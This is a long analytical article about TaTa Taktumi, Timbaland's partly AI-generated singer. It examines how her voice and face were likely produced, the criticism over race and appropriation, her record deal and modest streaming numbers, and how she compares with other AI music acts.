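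Voice-conversion tools are cheap and ordinary. Sound On Sound describes SoundID VoiceAI, a studio product with 30 built-in voices. Its latest update removes background noise so that musicians can convert phone recordings and quick demos. An extra set of ten children's voices costs $29. Open-source tools can learn a new voice from about ten minutes of clean singing. Stage Zero could have got that much by isolating the vocals of five or six songs made with TaTa's Persona. A person could then sing in TaTa's voice, though no one has that voice naturally.

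### Songs in a singer's own saved voice

Suno launched Voices, a feature for real voices, on 26 March 2026, one day after Pacific Music Group announced its hybrid artist. The timing is probably a coincidence, but the tool was available two months before "Not So Bad". Shulman (2026), in *Suno v5.5*, called Voices the feature users had requested most.

Suno's help page *Voices* describes how to save a voice and make songs with it. The user sings into a microphone or uploads a recording of between 15 seconds and four minutes, then keeps the best part, up to two minutes. If there is background music, the software separates the vocal first. Suno then shows a short phrase for the user to read aloud and checks whether the speaker and the singer are the same person. The user pastes in lyrics, describes a style and sets a slider for how closely the result should follow the saved voice, and Suno produces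 two songs. *Your Voice, Reimagined* (Phipps, 2026) advises recording for at least a minute because a longer sample gives steadier results.

The user never has to sing the song in question. Voices takes the timbre from a person and generates the performance, while voice conversion takes the performance from a person and replaces the timbre. Together with a Persona and an ordinary recording, that makes four ways to produce a vocal:

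| Method | Who performs the song | Whose timbre it has |
|---|---|---|
| Generation with a Persona | nobody | a generated singer's |
| Voice conversion | a person | the target voice's |
| Generation with Voices | nobody | a real person's |
| Ordinary recording | a person | that person's |

According to Suno's *Voices FAQ*, the Voices button replaced the Personas button in Suno's menu, though users can still find the older Personas under the name Style Personas. The same page lists v5.5 as the only model that supports Voices. As Constantin reported in September, Suno is retiring all its models from before v6, so Voices has to run on v6 to remain available. Alongside Voices, Suno launched Custom Models, which lets a subscriber tune up to three versions of v5.5 on music from their own catalogue.

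The spoken check would make it awkward to load TaTa's 2025 voice into Voices, since no one can read a phrase aloud in a generated voice. The performer could load her own voice instead.

### The making of "Not So Bad"

Public information about the recording of "Not So Bad" comes from the label's publicity. The articles in the Manila Bulletin, on GMA and in Bandwagon share a quotation from TaTa and much of their wording, so they count as one source.

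According to the label, the performer sang, Timbaland gave creative direction, and the team used AI selectively to turn people's ideas into new textures and arrangements. The label didn't name the software. "Selectively" is hard to interpret if AI supplied the arrangements, because an arrangement can include most of the instruments on a record.

The wording also differs between accounts. In Tapaganao's version, the "performance choices" and the final production remained "human-led", while the Manila Bulletin describes the vocal performance itself as "firmly in human hands". Tapaganao's wording could still fit generated vocals, since choosing among them would count as a performance choice and a person can lead work that software carries out. The claim of real vocals is more specific. It would be hard to defend if Suno had generated the singing from a saved voice, but easier if voice conversion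 was used, because a person would have performed the song.

### Fitting the accounts together

The simplest explanation is that TaTa began with a generated voice and got a human singer later. Timbaland gave a specific account of finding the voice, including the feature he used, at a time when several TaTa songs already existed. The label also said that the performer joined the project as a dancer and that vocal work came later. Timbaland seemed to allow for this order in March 2026, when he said that Stage Zero lets music, visuals and identity take shape "sometimes even in reverse order".

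The "real person" of late 2025 may have been dancing as TaTa. Jabbawockeez dancers appear in the "Glitch x Pulse" video, so the crew's connection with the project goes back at least to its filming. If the woman supplied only TaTa's movements, the Times report would have been accurate even while Suno still supplied the voice. But the label didn't say when she moved from dancing to singing, which could have been before "Rack It Up", or even before "Glitch x Pulse".

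If the first singles had a generated voice and "Not So Bad" has a dancer's natural one, TaTa's voice should have changed between December 2025 and May 2026. Stage Zero could have looked for a singer who resembled the generated voice, but by the label's account it found this performer through dance. Voice conversion, unlike the other explanations, would let her sing freely and still sound like the same TaTa. None of the makers has said they did this, and the company may have accepted a new voice, which few listeners would have noticed after two singles.

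A person may have sung from the beginning, and the makers may have invented the story of the found voice, but this is less likely. In the summer of 2025, critics were attacking Timbaland for replacing people with software. Pointing to a human vocalist would have been his best reply, but he didn't mention one.

The vocal on "Glitch x Pulse" is probably generated. A woman probably sang "Not So Bad", possibly with her voice converted by software. The vocal on "Rack It Up" could be generated or sung.

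### What would settle it

Credits would be the easiest evidence to publish. Bombshell by Bleu names the director of the "Glitch x Pulse" video, and another outlet listed the song's lyricists, but neither names a vocalist other than TaTa. Crediting a vocalist under a pseudonym would protect the performer's privacy while committing the makers to the claim that a person sang. It wouldn't rule out voice conversion, since the singer of a converted vocal also deserves a credit.

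The raw vocal tracks would show much more. A recording session produces several takes of each line, with wrong notes, room noise and talk in between, while a generated vocal comes out of a finished mix. Fans can already separate the voice from a released song with free software, but the result wouldn't prove much, because a generator can imitate breaths and a converter passes real ones through. The isolated vocals could still show whether TaTa's voice changed between "Glitch x Pulse" and "Not So Bad". A low cosine similarity would mean it had, while a high one would fit a single human singer, a good Persona and a good conversion equally well. The comparison would need similar passages from both songs, since rapping and high melodic singing can give different scores even for one person.

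A live performance in TaTa's voice would prove only that a person was performing, because voice conversion can run while somebody sings, as Herndon demonstrated. To show that the voice was her own, the performer would have to sing a verse without accompaniment or processing. She could do that behind a screen, or in front of a journalist who agreed not to name her.

The history of the Suno account would be better evidence for the first two singles than any of this. It should contain, in order, the original generation in which Timbaland heard the voice, the Persona he made from it and the songs that followed. He could show it without identifying anybody.

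### What "85 percent human" could measure

A human share of about 85 percent has been reported at least three times, described differently each time. Timbaland told ABC News, "I would say 85% human, 15% AI," without specifying what the percentages measured, probably in the interview listed in Good Morning America's *Artist and producer Timbaland starts venture incorporating AI into music* (2025), dated 28 August. In the Variety interview, as Blake quotes it, 85 percent was the human share of the video. The later Times feature put the human share at "eighty to eighty-five percent of the creative work".

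It isn't certain who gave the Times that last figure. The Timbaland Passion prints it among Timbaland's remarks without naming the speaker, and both of his partners were on the call. Timbaland had already used the number twice, so it was most likely his. The figure is the same for a video as for the whole project, so it is an impression, and nobody seems to have calculated it.

A calculation of AI's share of the work would depend heavily on whether it counted time saved or time spent. Timbaland also said, according to NextShark, that AI tools had cut his production time "from three months to two days". If that is right, the tools saved about 88 of 90 days, and one could say they did nearly 98 percent of the work. But people might fill nearly all of the two remaining days, so measured by time spent, the work would be almost entirely human.

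A person's choices could also be measured in bits of information. Choosing one version out of twenty takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. MusicGen represents a three-minute song as 36,000 tokens, each with 2,048 possible values, or 11 bits, for a total of 396,000 bits. The choice of version determines very little of that. But bits are a poor measure of artistic importance, because people don't decide most of the detail in an ordinary recording either, such as the exact shape of every cymbal crash.

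We can't tell from any of these shares whose voice is on the recordings. If people did most of the other tasks, the makers could honestly report an 85 percent human share even if no human sang the vocal.

### "Autonomous" and "learning"

An autonomous artist would at least have to decide what to make and when it was finished. By the makers' account, people decide both. Timbaland chooses the demo and the prompt, then picks and edits the version to keep, and human lyricists supply the words. Pacific Music Group now runs the release campaigns. Suno determines many musical features of a song, some of them important, but it does this for every user, and only after a person has asked for something.

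Timbaland himself rejected the idea of an autonomous artist within months. He told Variety that he still had to "think about it and build it", and that people should use AI "as a collaborator, not as a creator". His partner Mudaliar had chosen his words more carefully at the launch, describing fully autonomous performers as something Stage Zero was building. The plan isn't absurd, because a company with the tools of 2026 could have a language model write lyrics and prompts, another model rank the results, and software publish the winner every week. Stage Zero hasn't shown such a system, and its publicity has moved the other way, toward a performer with lived experience.

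The claim that TaTa learns is no better supported. Making a song with Suno doesn't change the model's weights, and a Persona is a snapshot of one earlier song, so TaTa couldn't improve by singing in June 2025. The Custom Models feature would come closer to learning, because Stage Zero could tune a model on TaTa's songs and use it to make more. But that feature arrived nine months after the claim, people would still choose the training songs, and there is no sign that the company has used it.

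## The face, the video and the choice of an Asian woman

The first publicity image of TaTa appeared in June 2025, four months before Stage Zero released any of her songs. Michigan Public describes it as an uncanny picture of a blank-faced woman with pink hair and a tiny face tattoo. JAM'N 95.7's *Timbaland Signs AI Artist 'TaTa' After Launching New Entertainment Company* (2025) describes her hair as pink and black. The character is a young Asian woman, and the founders don't seem to have explained publicly why they designed her that way.

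They have also said less about making the picture than about making the songs. NextShark credits it to "MoCity Jones/SUNO", so someone using the name MoCity Jones probably designed it. Suno's part is unclear, because the company sells a music generator and the credit may only mean that it sent out the file. The Smash Magazine mentions an "assortment of multimedia tools" but names only Suno. Rolling Stone India doesn't name the AI video tools planned for her music videos either.

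### Keeping one face across many shots

A single picture of a character is easy to generate, but a video needs the same face across many clips, and a prompt for a pink-haired woman with a face tattoo produces a different woman each time. In 2025 most video generators made clips of only five to ten seconds, so a three-minute video needed at least 18 clips, and usually many more because music videos cut quickly.

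The simplest remedy is to give the video model a reference image to start from. Metaphrenie's *Emma Peters* describes how the studio did this for its own AI-generated music video. It used the image generator Midjourney to make a still for every shot, ran the stills through six video models and kept whichever result suited the moment. Some models were better at faces and others at movement. A face can still change within a clip, especially when the head turns, because a picture taken from the front doesn't show what the character looks like from the side.

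Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The team collects perhaps 20 or 30 pictures of the character and trains the model on them until it connects a made-up word with that face. Adjusting every weight would be expensive, so people commonly use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's tables of weights, and B and A are two much thinner tables that multiply out to the same size as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B only 16 columns wide and A only 16 rows high, the correction needs 131,072 numbers, less than one percent as many. An ordinary studio can afford that. NVIDIA's *Press Play on Don Diablo’s Music Video* describes a production in which the "identity modeling" of the DJ Don Diablo ran on one desktop computer, while an online service did the final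 animation. (NVIDIA makes the graphics card in that computer, so it had a reason to stress how little equipment the job took.)

The team can also film a real performer and put the character's face over hers. The classic method uses one encoder, E, and two decoders. Both faces go through E, which reduces each picture to a short description, and each decoder learns to rebuild only one of the faces:

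D₁(E(x₁)) ≈ x₁ and D₂(E(x₂)) ≈ x₂

Here x₁ is a picture of the performer and x₂ a picture of the character. Because E serves both faces, it tends to describe a smile, a glance or a tilted head in the same way for each of them. To make the swap, the software encodes the performer and decodes with the character's decoder:

y = D₂(E(x₁))

The result, y, is the character's face with the performer's expression. The software then blends this face into the original frame. Voice conversion does something similar with a song. No real person has TaTa's face, so the team would first have to generate pictures of it from many angles, probably with one of the other two methods.

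For the dancing in "Glitch x Pulse", a filmed performer with a replaced face is the most likely of the three. If the woman behind TaTa did join the project as a dancer, generating the dancing would have been strange. Video models in 2025 were also bad at precise choreography. A replaced face often flickers when a hand passes in front of it or the head turns fully sideways, so viewers could look for that. The makers could settle the matter by showing the footage from before they added the effects.

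### The "Glitch x Pulse" video

Mike Ho directed the video for "Glitch X Pulse." According to Complex, it mixes live-action performers with AI-generated images in bright colors, and TaTa appears alongside Timbaland and dances with the Jabbawockeez. The Express Tribune describes robotic choreography in a neon-lit world. Bombshell by Bleu describes a city made of zeros and ones, where the masked dancers cut through streams of pixels.

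The Jabbawockeez formed in 2003 and won the first season of *America's Best Dance Crew* in 2008, according to the Philippine news site Rappler. They were a practical choice because their masks cover the whole face, so TaTa's was one of very few faces that the effects team had to keep consistent. A performer from the crew's network would also be used to appearing before large audiences anonymously.

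This much live action departs from the launch plan, which was for AI tools to generate the videos. Whether people made 85 percent of the video, as Timbaland claimed in the Variety interview that Blake quotes, depends on what he was counting. Fifteen percent of a three-minute video is 27 seconds, and the star of a music video is normally on screen for much longer. If every shot of TaTa has a generated face, AI had a part in far more than 15 percent of the running time. But a face takes up only a small part of most frames, so the claim could easily be true by area of the picture. It's also plausible if he meant the work of making the video, given the director, dancers, camera crew and editing.

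The video got a hostile reception. The rapper JID wrote on X, "Turkish Airline Hairline Timbaland strikes again smh." The joke refers to men who fly to Turkey for hair transplants and contains no argument about AI. It made news because a respected rapper had publicly mocked one of the most admired producers in his own field. VICE's *JID Calls out ‘Turkish Airline Hairline’ Timbaland Over His AI Music ‘Artist’* reports that many users agreed with him, and it calls the video soulless.

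Earlier in 2025, Timbaland had himself called new music soulless on the podcast *The Inner Court*, and blamed the divisive 2024 presidential election. He said AI was the only thing with a genuine soul at the moment. One user quoted by The Express Tribune responded, "AI is finally making music as empty as Timbaland said ours was." The newspaper also found it ironic that the song mentions Doechii, a rapper whose emotionally direct songs were in the charts that year.

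Timbaland had a few defenders. Happy Mag's *Roast away, but at least Timbaland is not afraid of the future* argued that people disliked the project because it was unfamiliar, and that being unfamiliar was the point. That may explain some of the mockery, but it doesn't address the complaints about who TaTa is supposed to be, which began before anyone had heard her.

### The line about immigration

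The most quoted words in the song are "I put ice on my shooter / he gonna duck immigration". In rap slang, ice is jewelry and a shooter is an armed associate. ICE is also the U.S. agency that carries out deportations, and its raids were in the news throughout 2025. The line is a pun in which the jewelry somehow protects the gunman from the agents.

AllHipHop's *Timbaland Sparks Outrage With AI-Generated Artist Accused Of Cultural Appropriation* says the lyrics led to concern about using AI to simulate Black identity. The users whom AllHipHop and Blake quote object to a non-Black character rapping like this at all, not to the deportation joke itself. One accused Timbaland of inventing a non-Black artist to "embody Black culture" so he could exploit it without guilt.

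"Simulate" is partly wrong if people wrote the lyrics, as the song's credits indicate. Timbaland is also a Black producer working in a style he helped to create, so he is hardly an outsider. But the user's point was about who fronts the song. A Black rapper who used the same line would get the attention and some of the money, whereas here both go to a character and the company that owns her. In *Tata... for Now*, the musician Kokayi also blames people in the culture, himself included, for preparing the ground for Timbaland's move. He argues that hip-hop had already been "parsed out and sold in separate packaging".

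### Why an Asian woman?

Objections on behalf of Asian performers came first, within days of the launch. People of Color in Tech's *Timbaland's New Artist Is An AI-Generated Asian Woman* (2025) collected several from social media. A Reddit user called the project "literal cultural appropriation" because the money wouldn't go to the people the character resembled. Another person pointed out that many pop singers of Asian descent would love to have Timbaland as their producer. NextShark, which covers Asian American news, reported that online commenters also asked why the label's first act was a digital Asian woman and not a living Asian performer.

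The argument behind these posts is roughly that Stage Zero is responsible for TaTa's race and sex, because a generated character has neither until somebody chooses them. On this view, the choice has commercial value because real Asian women, above all the stars of K-pop, have built a worldwide audience for pop singers who look something like TaTa. A company that uses the look without hiring such a woman benefits from their work and gives nothing back, and Stage Zero could have signed one instead.

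Its weakest point is the commercial value, because no one outside the company knows why the designers chose this look, though the name A-pop suggests they had K-pop in mind. Kyla Jenée Lacey, a poet writing in TheHub.news on 6 June 2025, joked that the A stood for "already appropriated". Her main complaint was about money more than race. She wrote that there are plenty of undiscovered artists and the problem is paying them, which a producer can avoid by making both the music and the singer on a computer.

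The claim about the alternative is stronger than it may look, because a producer's time is limited and the time Timbaland spends on TaTa is time a singer could have had. This holds although he told his critics he would keep working with real artists, and although nothing shows that a particular Asian singer lost a contract to TaTa. He also knew how to make records with an Asian pop star, as Michigan Public lists the Japanese-American singer Hikaru Utada among his past collaborators.

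The NPR critic whose essay Michigan Public carried also made an argument about gender. The critic saw "something off" in a man "puppeteering a femme-presenting virtual idol" and profiting from a female voice without paying for it or giving a woman any creative say. By Timbaland's account, Suno generated the voice at the time, so there was no singer to pay. That doesn't answer the critic, because Suno's model could produce a convincing female voice only by learning from recordings of real singers, and as far as anyone knows, none of them got a share of TaTa's income. Creative say also involves more than singing. All three founders of Stage Zero are men, although at least two of the four credited lyricists on "Glitch x Pulse" appear to be women.

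Timbaland's description of the business fits the charge that TaTa is a product. In American Songwriter's *From Studio to Stage*, published in late 2025, he called her his flagship, imagined her in a video game and on branded glasses, and said he wanted to be "the musical Walt Disney". The comparison also fits in a way he may not have intended. For *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs*, Disney had Adriana Caselotti sing the part and filmed the dancer Marge Champion as a guide for the animators. The film credited neither woman, and the studio owned the character.

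He also told the magazine why he hid the performer. He said that many talented people want to be anonymous and that the technology gives a voice to those who suffer from anxiety. This is a fair point about anonymity in general, and plenty of musicians wear masks, but he didn't say that it applied to the woman behind TaTa.

### "A homecoming"

The makers' main reply to all this was the performer's Filipino heritage, which Pacific Music Group announced when it signed her in March 2026. "This isn't just a signing, it's a homecoming," said Serbin, the label's chief executive, in a statement quoted by Music Business Worldwide. The release described a personal journey back to her Asian roots. Serbin also spoke openly about the business side, saying that revealing her human identity now "creates the perfect bridge into Asia", where his company managed her.

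If the announcement is true, it meets part of the criticism. A living Asian performer does have a job because of TaTa, and probably a paid one, so the commenters in NextShark's report got something close to what they had asked for. It also changes how one might hear the immigration joke, since a Filipino-American who raps about dodging deportation may be joking about something her own community fears. (This would apply only if she had a say in the line, and the vocal on that song was probably generated.)

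Stereogum's *Timbaland’s AI Artist Signs With Ne-Yo’s Label, Which Is News To Ne-Yo* quotes the release, but its writer still wonders why these companies don't want to invest in actual humans with Filipino heritage. Taken literally, the question ignores the performer the companies had just announced. But investing in a singer usually means building up her name, and this name belongs to Stage Zero. If the performer left, she couldn't easily take fans with her, and another dancer could wear the same generated face.

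It also matters whether the character or the woman came first. The press release for "Not So Bad", reposted by a Philippine blog as *Tata Taktumi Releases New Single ‘Not So Bad’ via Pacific Music Group* (2026), says that Timbaland noticed the dancer's potential and saw a chance to "evolve the role". That suggests the role already existed, so Stage Zero probably invented an Asian woman and later found a Filipino-American to play her. In that case her heritage can't be the reason for the design. The release doesn't say when she joined, though, and the designers may have modeled the face on hers from the start. But that would have been an excellent answer to the critics of June 2025, and it's hard to see why the company would have withheld it for nine months.

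The publicity has only gradually drawn attention to the performer. The March release, printed in KCrush as *Pacific Music Group Named Exclusive Asia Manager and Worldwide Label* (2026), includes a short biography that describes TaTa as "part human craft and creativity, part machine collaboration", which could apply to almost any record made with a computer. By May the biography said that a Filipino-American artist performs her and that the heritage influences her artistic identity. Neither the May release nor the Manila Bulletin article gives an example of that influence, such as a lyric in Tagalog or a Filipino collaborator.

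Her own view of the role is hard to find, and her one statement in the May release reveals little about it. The statement is about the honor of working with a great producer, and in the blog's copy it still has the words "Quote for approval" in front of it. Publicists often draft quotations for artists to approve, so the label isn't a sign of wrongdoing.

She could answer most of the remaining questions without giving her name, in an interview about how she was hired, whether she shares in the income and what she may refuse to do. Her answers wouldn't satisfy those who object to a non-Black character performing Black music, because that objection doesn't depend on whether an Asian woman was hired.

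### Hatsune Miku

Hatsune Miku shows that a virtual singer can have a publicly credited voice. Crypton Future Media, a company in Sapporo, Japan, released her in August 2007 as singing software. The illustrator KEI drew the character on the box, a sixteen-year-old girl with long turquoise pigtails. Her voice comes from the actress Saki Fujita, who recorded long series of syllables at different pitches. Engineers cut the recordings into short pieces, such as the transition from a "k" to an "a". A user enters the lyrics and a note for each syllable, and the software joins the right pieces and shifts them to the right pitch.

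Fujita therefore never sang most of Miku's songs, but she agreed to lend her voice for this purpose, and her name has been public from the beginning. Fans know that an actress supplied the sounds, and Miku has still filled concert halls as a projection on a screen with a live band. Crypton also gives people more freedom to use the character than Stage Zero does. People who buy the software can sell the songs they write with it, and fans may draw and adapt Miku for non-commercial purposes.

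Credit doesn't remove every objection, because Miku is still a teenage girl designed by a company, and many of the people who write what she sings are men. The NPR critic's puppeteer image therefore applies to her too. But Crypton presented her as an instrument, and nobody had to wonder whether a hidden woman was doing the work. Her example also weakens any suggestion that a virtual singer needs a secret performer to keep her appeal.

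### FN Meka

The closer precedent is FN Meka, a virtual rapper with green braids and green eyes. Anthony Martini and Brandon Le created him at their company, Factory New. By the time Capitol Records signed him in August 2022, he had 10 million followers on TikTok, according to Oreskovic and Kahn (2022). His first single for the label, "Florida Water", featured the rapper Gunna.

The deal lasted less than two weeks. According to XXL, people found a 2019 song in which the character used the N-word, along with posts that showed him as a victim of police brutality. Industry Blackout, an activist group in the music business, called him an offensive caricature and wanted Capitol to end the deal and give the money to charity or to the label's Black artists. Fortune (2022) reported that Capitol dropped him at once and apologized for signing the project "without asking enough questions about equity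 and the creative process".

Martini had said that a person supplied the voice and AI produced nearly everything else, but others disputed how much AI was used. Factory New had gained attention by making its character sound more artificial than he probably was, as Stage Zero did three years later.

TaTa's makers haven't done anything as crude as the police-brutality posts, and her critics have complained more about appropriation than about mockery of Asian women. She was also harder to drop, because Stage Zero owns her and in 2025 activists had no outside label to pressure. Pacific Music Group signed her after nine months of public criticism, so it couldn't claim, as Capitol did, that it hadn't known what to ask.

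Martini gave a reply much like the one about Filipino heritage, saying that the anonymous man behind FN Meka's voice was Black. FN Meka still lost its contract, and soon afterward a rapper called Kyle the Hooligan said that he had been the original voice and that the makers had promised him a share in the project but never paid him. The woman behind TaTa may be happy with her terms. If she isn't, she would probably have to give up her anonymity to say so, and her contract may not allow that.

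## The record deal, the plays and the streaming services' rules

In March 2026, Stage Zero made Pacific Music Group TaTa's exclusive manager in Asia and her worldwide record label for all upcoming releases, according to Music Business Worldwide. Its work in Asia covers release campaigns, partnerships, press, market positioning and the long-term development of her brand. A label earns mainly from recordings, while a manager usually takes 15 to 20 percent of a client's earnings, including from advertising. If TaTa earns more from brands than from songs, as Stage Zero's plans imply, the management role will be worth more than the label role.

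Wieduwilt (2026) pointed out in *TaTa Taktumi signs with PMG at 2,200 monthly Spotify listeners* that the companies disclosed no financial terms. They also haven't said how long the contract lasts, how many songs it covers or what the performer gets. A label can sign an act without paying anything up front, so the signing alone doesn't show that Pacific Music risked much money on her. The word "upcoming" seems to exclude "Glitch x Pulse" and "Rack It Up", which Stage Zero presumably still controls.

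Jonathan Serbin's talk of a "homecoming" also suited the label's business plan. According to Pacific Music Group's launch statement, *Global Music Powerhouses NE-YO, Sonu Nigam, MC Jin*, the label wanted to develop Asian talent and offer international artists a way into Asia, which Serbin said had half the world's population and three of the ten largest music markets. TaTa fits both aims, as an American project with a performer of Filipino heritage.

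On 30 March the label presented the deal again in South Korea, where it had recently opened a branch. Kim reported in *Pacific Music Group Partners with Stage Zero for Exclusive Management* that the label planned new music and a series of collaborations across Asia. In *Pacific Music Group partners with Timbaland’s hybrid artist TaTa*, Aurelius (2026) called the deal one of the more interesting moves in Asian music so far and left open whether audiences would accept hybrid performers.

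Wieduwilt was more skeptical and called the performer's secret identity a "structural liability" in Korea and Japan, where fans want to know whom they are following. But Ado, a Japanese singer who hides her face, has toured arenas around the world. PLAVE, a Korean group of five anonymous performers who appear as animated characters, sold more than a million copies of an EP in one week in 2025. Fans of both acts have heard the same people sing and talk for several years, though, and TaTa's audience has had very little of that.

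### Ne-Yo and the photographer

Ne-Yo didn't know that Pacific Music Group, which most headlines called "Ne-Yo's label", had signed TaTa. A photographer told him at Los Angeles airport, according to TMZ's *Ne-Yo Confused About His Label Signing A.I. Artist TaTa* (2026), published the day after the announcement. "My label signed an AI artist?" he asked, as quoted by Stereogum. He said that somebody there was clearly working without his knowledge. He then approved of the idea, on the condition that real songwriters and producers were behind it.

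Ne-Yo's surprise means that readers who took the deal as his endorsement of TaTa were wrong. The company may still have followed its rules, because the launch statement gave him, Sonu Nigam and MC Jin the job of mentoring artists and advising on talent, which doesn't necessarily include approving contracts.

### How many people listened

The "Glitch x Pulse" video had roughly 196,000 views on YouTube by 30 March 2026, according to V101.9's *Ne-Yo Learns of AI Artist Signing Through Airport Encounter, Supports Human-Led Production*. That averages about 1,150 views a day if the video came out on 10 October. The station concluded that the project had not yet drawn significant interest from fans.

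Her audience on Spotify was even smaller. On 26 March, Wieduwilt counted fewer than 2,200 monthly listeners and about 45,000 streams of "Glitch x Pulse". Monthly listeners are the different accounts that played an artist in the last 28 days, and a stream is a play of at least 30 seconds.

The numbers in Wieduwilt's newsletter are probably right. Spotify shows monthly listeners and play counts publicly, so any reader could have checked them that week. The newsletter isn't an ideal source, because it sells courses and promotion to people who make music with AI, but that business would make it more tempting to exaggerate an AI singer's audience than to understate it.

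The monthly figure doesn't show how popular TaTa was at her peak. By late March, "Rack It Up" had been out for more than three months, and the count no longer included anyone who had played either single only in its first weeks. The total of 45,000 streams does include those early plays, and it is also low.

The video got more than four times as many views on YouTube as the song got streams on Spotify. This might be because many viewers came from the argument about it on social media, watched once and left. YouTube's public count can also include views from paid advertisements, and Stage Zero hasn't said whether it bought any.

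Nobody seems to have reported a play count for "Not So Bad" or a newer Spotify figure for TaTa. The label's press text, reposted as *New single marks the latest project*, says that the project has "drawn global attention" but gives no numbers. The label would have had reason to advertise a hit, so the lack of numbers suggests that the single wasn't one. Still, the latest known counts are more than eight months old and don't show what Pacific Music's campaign achieved.

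### What 45,000 streams pay

Spotify doesn't pay a fixed price per stream. It passes on roughly two thirds of its revenue to rightsholders and divides the money for recordings in proportion to plays:

payment = pool × (plays of the song ÷ all plays)

The amount per play therefore changes with the month, the country and the number of paying subscribers. Common estimates for recordings run from $0.003 to $0.005, which gives:

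45,000 × $0.003 = $135

45,000 × $0.005 = $225

The distributor, the producer and anyone else with a share would have to split this amount. Songwriters are paid separately and get much less per play. The song had enough plays to qualify for payment, since Spotify pays nothing for a recording with fewer than 1,000 streams in the past year. YouTube would add something, but even several times this amount wouldn't pay for a video with a director, a dance crew and digital effects.

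Much larger audiences don't guarantee a living either. *Global pop star says she can't afford to take a week off* (Berger, 2025) describes how the Iranian-Dutch singer Sevdaliza struggled to make ends meet from streaming with more than a million monthly listeners, over 450 times TaTa's audience.

### Xania Monet, Breaking Rust and The Velvet Sundown

Other acts made with AI had far more listeners in 2025. Xania Monet is an R&B singer created by Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi who writes the lyrics and uses Suno to generate the music and the voice. In early November 2025, Billboard counted about 44 million streams of her music in the United States alone, nearly a thousand times the count for "Glitch x Pulse". At the rates above, those streams would earn between $132,000 and $220,000.

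Monet's creator signed with Hallwood Media in a deal that KQED's *AI Is Coming for the Music Industry* reported as worth $3 million. That figure comes from a Billboard report that offers had reached $3 million during the bidding, so the final contract may have been for less. Jones has stayed prominent since then. In November 2026, Monet won all three main prizes at the first American awards for AI music, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zeka Müzik Ödüllerinde Üç Büyük Ödül Tek İsimde Toplandı* (2026). She didn't have to compete with human singers there, but the wins still suggest some staying power, since many viral acts are forgotten after a year.

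Breaking Rust is an AI country act with a gruff male voice. No well-known producer had presented it, but its song "Walk My Walk" reached number one on a Billboard sales chart in November 2025, when the act had more than two million monthly listeners on Spotify.

The Velvet Sundown, a rock band with four invented members, appeared in June 2025 and passed a million monthly listeners in July. KQED reports a million plays, probably confusing plays with listeners. Wieduwilt mentions 550,000 listeners within 30 days and says the band got there without hiding behind a persona. The claim about the persona is wrong, because the band's publicity pictures showed the invented members and an account in its name at first denied using AI. The band's Spotify biography didn't describe it as a synthetic project until July.

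| Act | Audience | Chart result | Record deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaTa Taktumi | under 2,200 monthly listeners, March 2026 | none known | Pacific Music Group, terms undisclosed |
| Xania Monet | about 44 million US streams by November 2025 | No. 1, R&B Digital Song Sales; No. 30, Adult R&B Airplay | Hallwood Media, reportedly up to $3 million |
| Breaking Rust | over 2 million monthly listeners, November 2025 | No. 1, Country Digital Song Sales | none known |
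| The Velvet Sundown | over 1 million monthly listeners, July 2025 | none known | none known |

### What the charts measure

Breaking Rust topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart, which counts only one week's paid downloads in the United States. Some headlines said it had topped "the country chart", but Billboard's main country chart is Hot Country Songs, which combines streams, radio audience and sales.

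Few people still buy downloads because most listeners have moved to streaming, and downloads bring in only about two percent of the American record industry's revenue. "Walk My Walk" needed only about 3,000 sales to reach number one. At $0.99 to $1.29 each, those cost between $2,970 and $3,870 in total. A rich fan or the song's maker could afford that, so chart compilers watch for bulk purchases. There's no evidence that anyone bought Breaking Rust's position this way.

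Adult R&B Airplay ranks songs by how often a panel of radio stations plays them. Monet's number 30 there is arguably a better result than her number one in sales, because programmers at several stations had to choose the song over others, though they may have been responding to the publicity.

An artist's monthly listeners are the accounts that played the artist at least once that month. A song on a popular playlist can reach many listeners who never learn the singer's name. Breaking Rust had two million monthly listeners, but "Walk My Walk" had only 3,000 buyers, which suggests that most of the listeners weren't very attached to the song. TaTa, though, had fewer listeners in a month than "Walk My Walk" had buyers in a week.

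### Did Timbaland's name bring listeners?

It brought publicity. In October 2025, KQED mentioned TaTa in the same paragraph as Xania Monet and The Velvet Sundown, although she had released her first song only a week before. Timbaland's reputation probably also helped Stage Zero get the Jabbawockeez, Fivio Foreign and the record deal.

Few of those who heard about TaTa became regular listeners. Timbaland's name seems to have been enough to get TaTa a small audience but not a large one. The other three acts in the table are famous because they succeeded, so a typical AI-generated track is a fairer comparison. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and hardly anybody hears most of them. Compared with those, 45,000 streams is an excellent result, and an unknown producer probably wouldn't have got it with the same song.

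TaTa may have been hurt by the order of events, because people knew she was artificial four months before they could hear a single, and many had formed an opinion of the project before they could judge the music. By contrast, listeners often came across The Velvet Sundown's songs in a playlist, with no idea that software had made them. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer, 97 percent of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. If passing meant judging all three correctly, random guessing would have produced a pass rate of 12.5 percent. The actual rate of 3 percent suggests that the chosen songs actively misled people, so the test is better evidence of how convincing AI music can be than of how convincing it usually is.

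Ipsos repeated the survey in 2026 with 9,000 people in eight countries. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 61 percent of streaming users would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity. TaTa's numbers look as if many people played a song once for that reason.

Monet's case counts against this explanation, because her audience kept growing after news outlets had widely reported that her voice was generated. Jones does tell interviewers that the lyrics come from her own life, which gives listeners a person to care about, whereas Stage Zero began with a character who had no story behind her. Or people may have liked Monet's songs more, and the public numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

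### Spotify's badge and credits

On 11 August 2026, Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artificial performers. The badge appears on the artist's profile, in search results and next to tracks in playlists, and Spotify planned to roll it out from mid-September. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) quotes the company as saying the badge is "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". A singer-songwriter who releases music under her own name and face therefore wouldn't need one, even if she generated every note with Suno.

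Artists can declare an AI persona themselves, and Spotify also reviews profiles for names, identities or images that appear to come from generative AI. Spotify keeps music from badged profiles out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026). People can still search for a badged artist, but new listeners won't come across the artist by accident, which is how many of The Velvet Sundown's listeners found the band.

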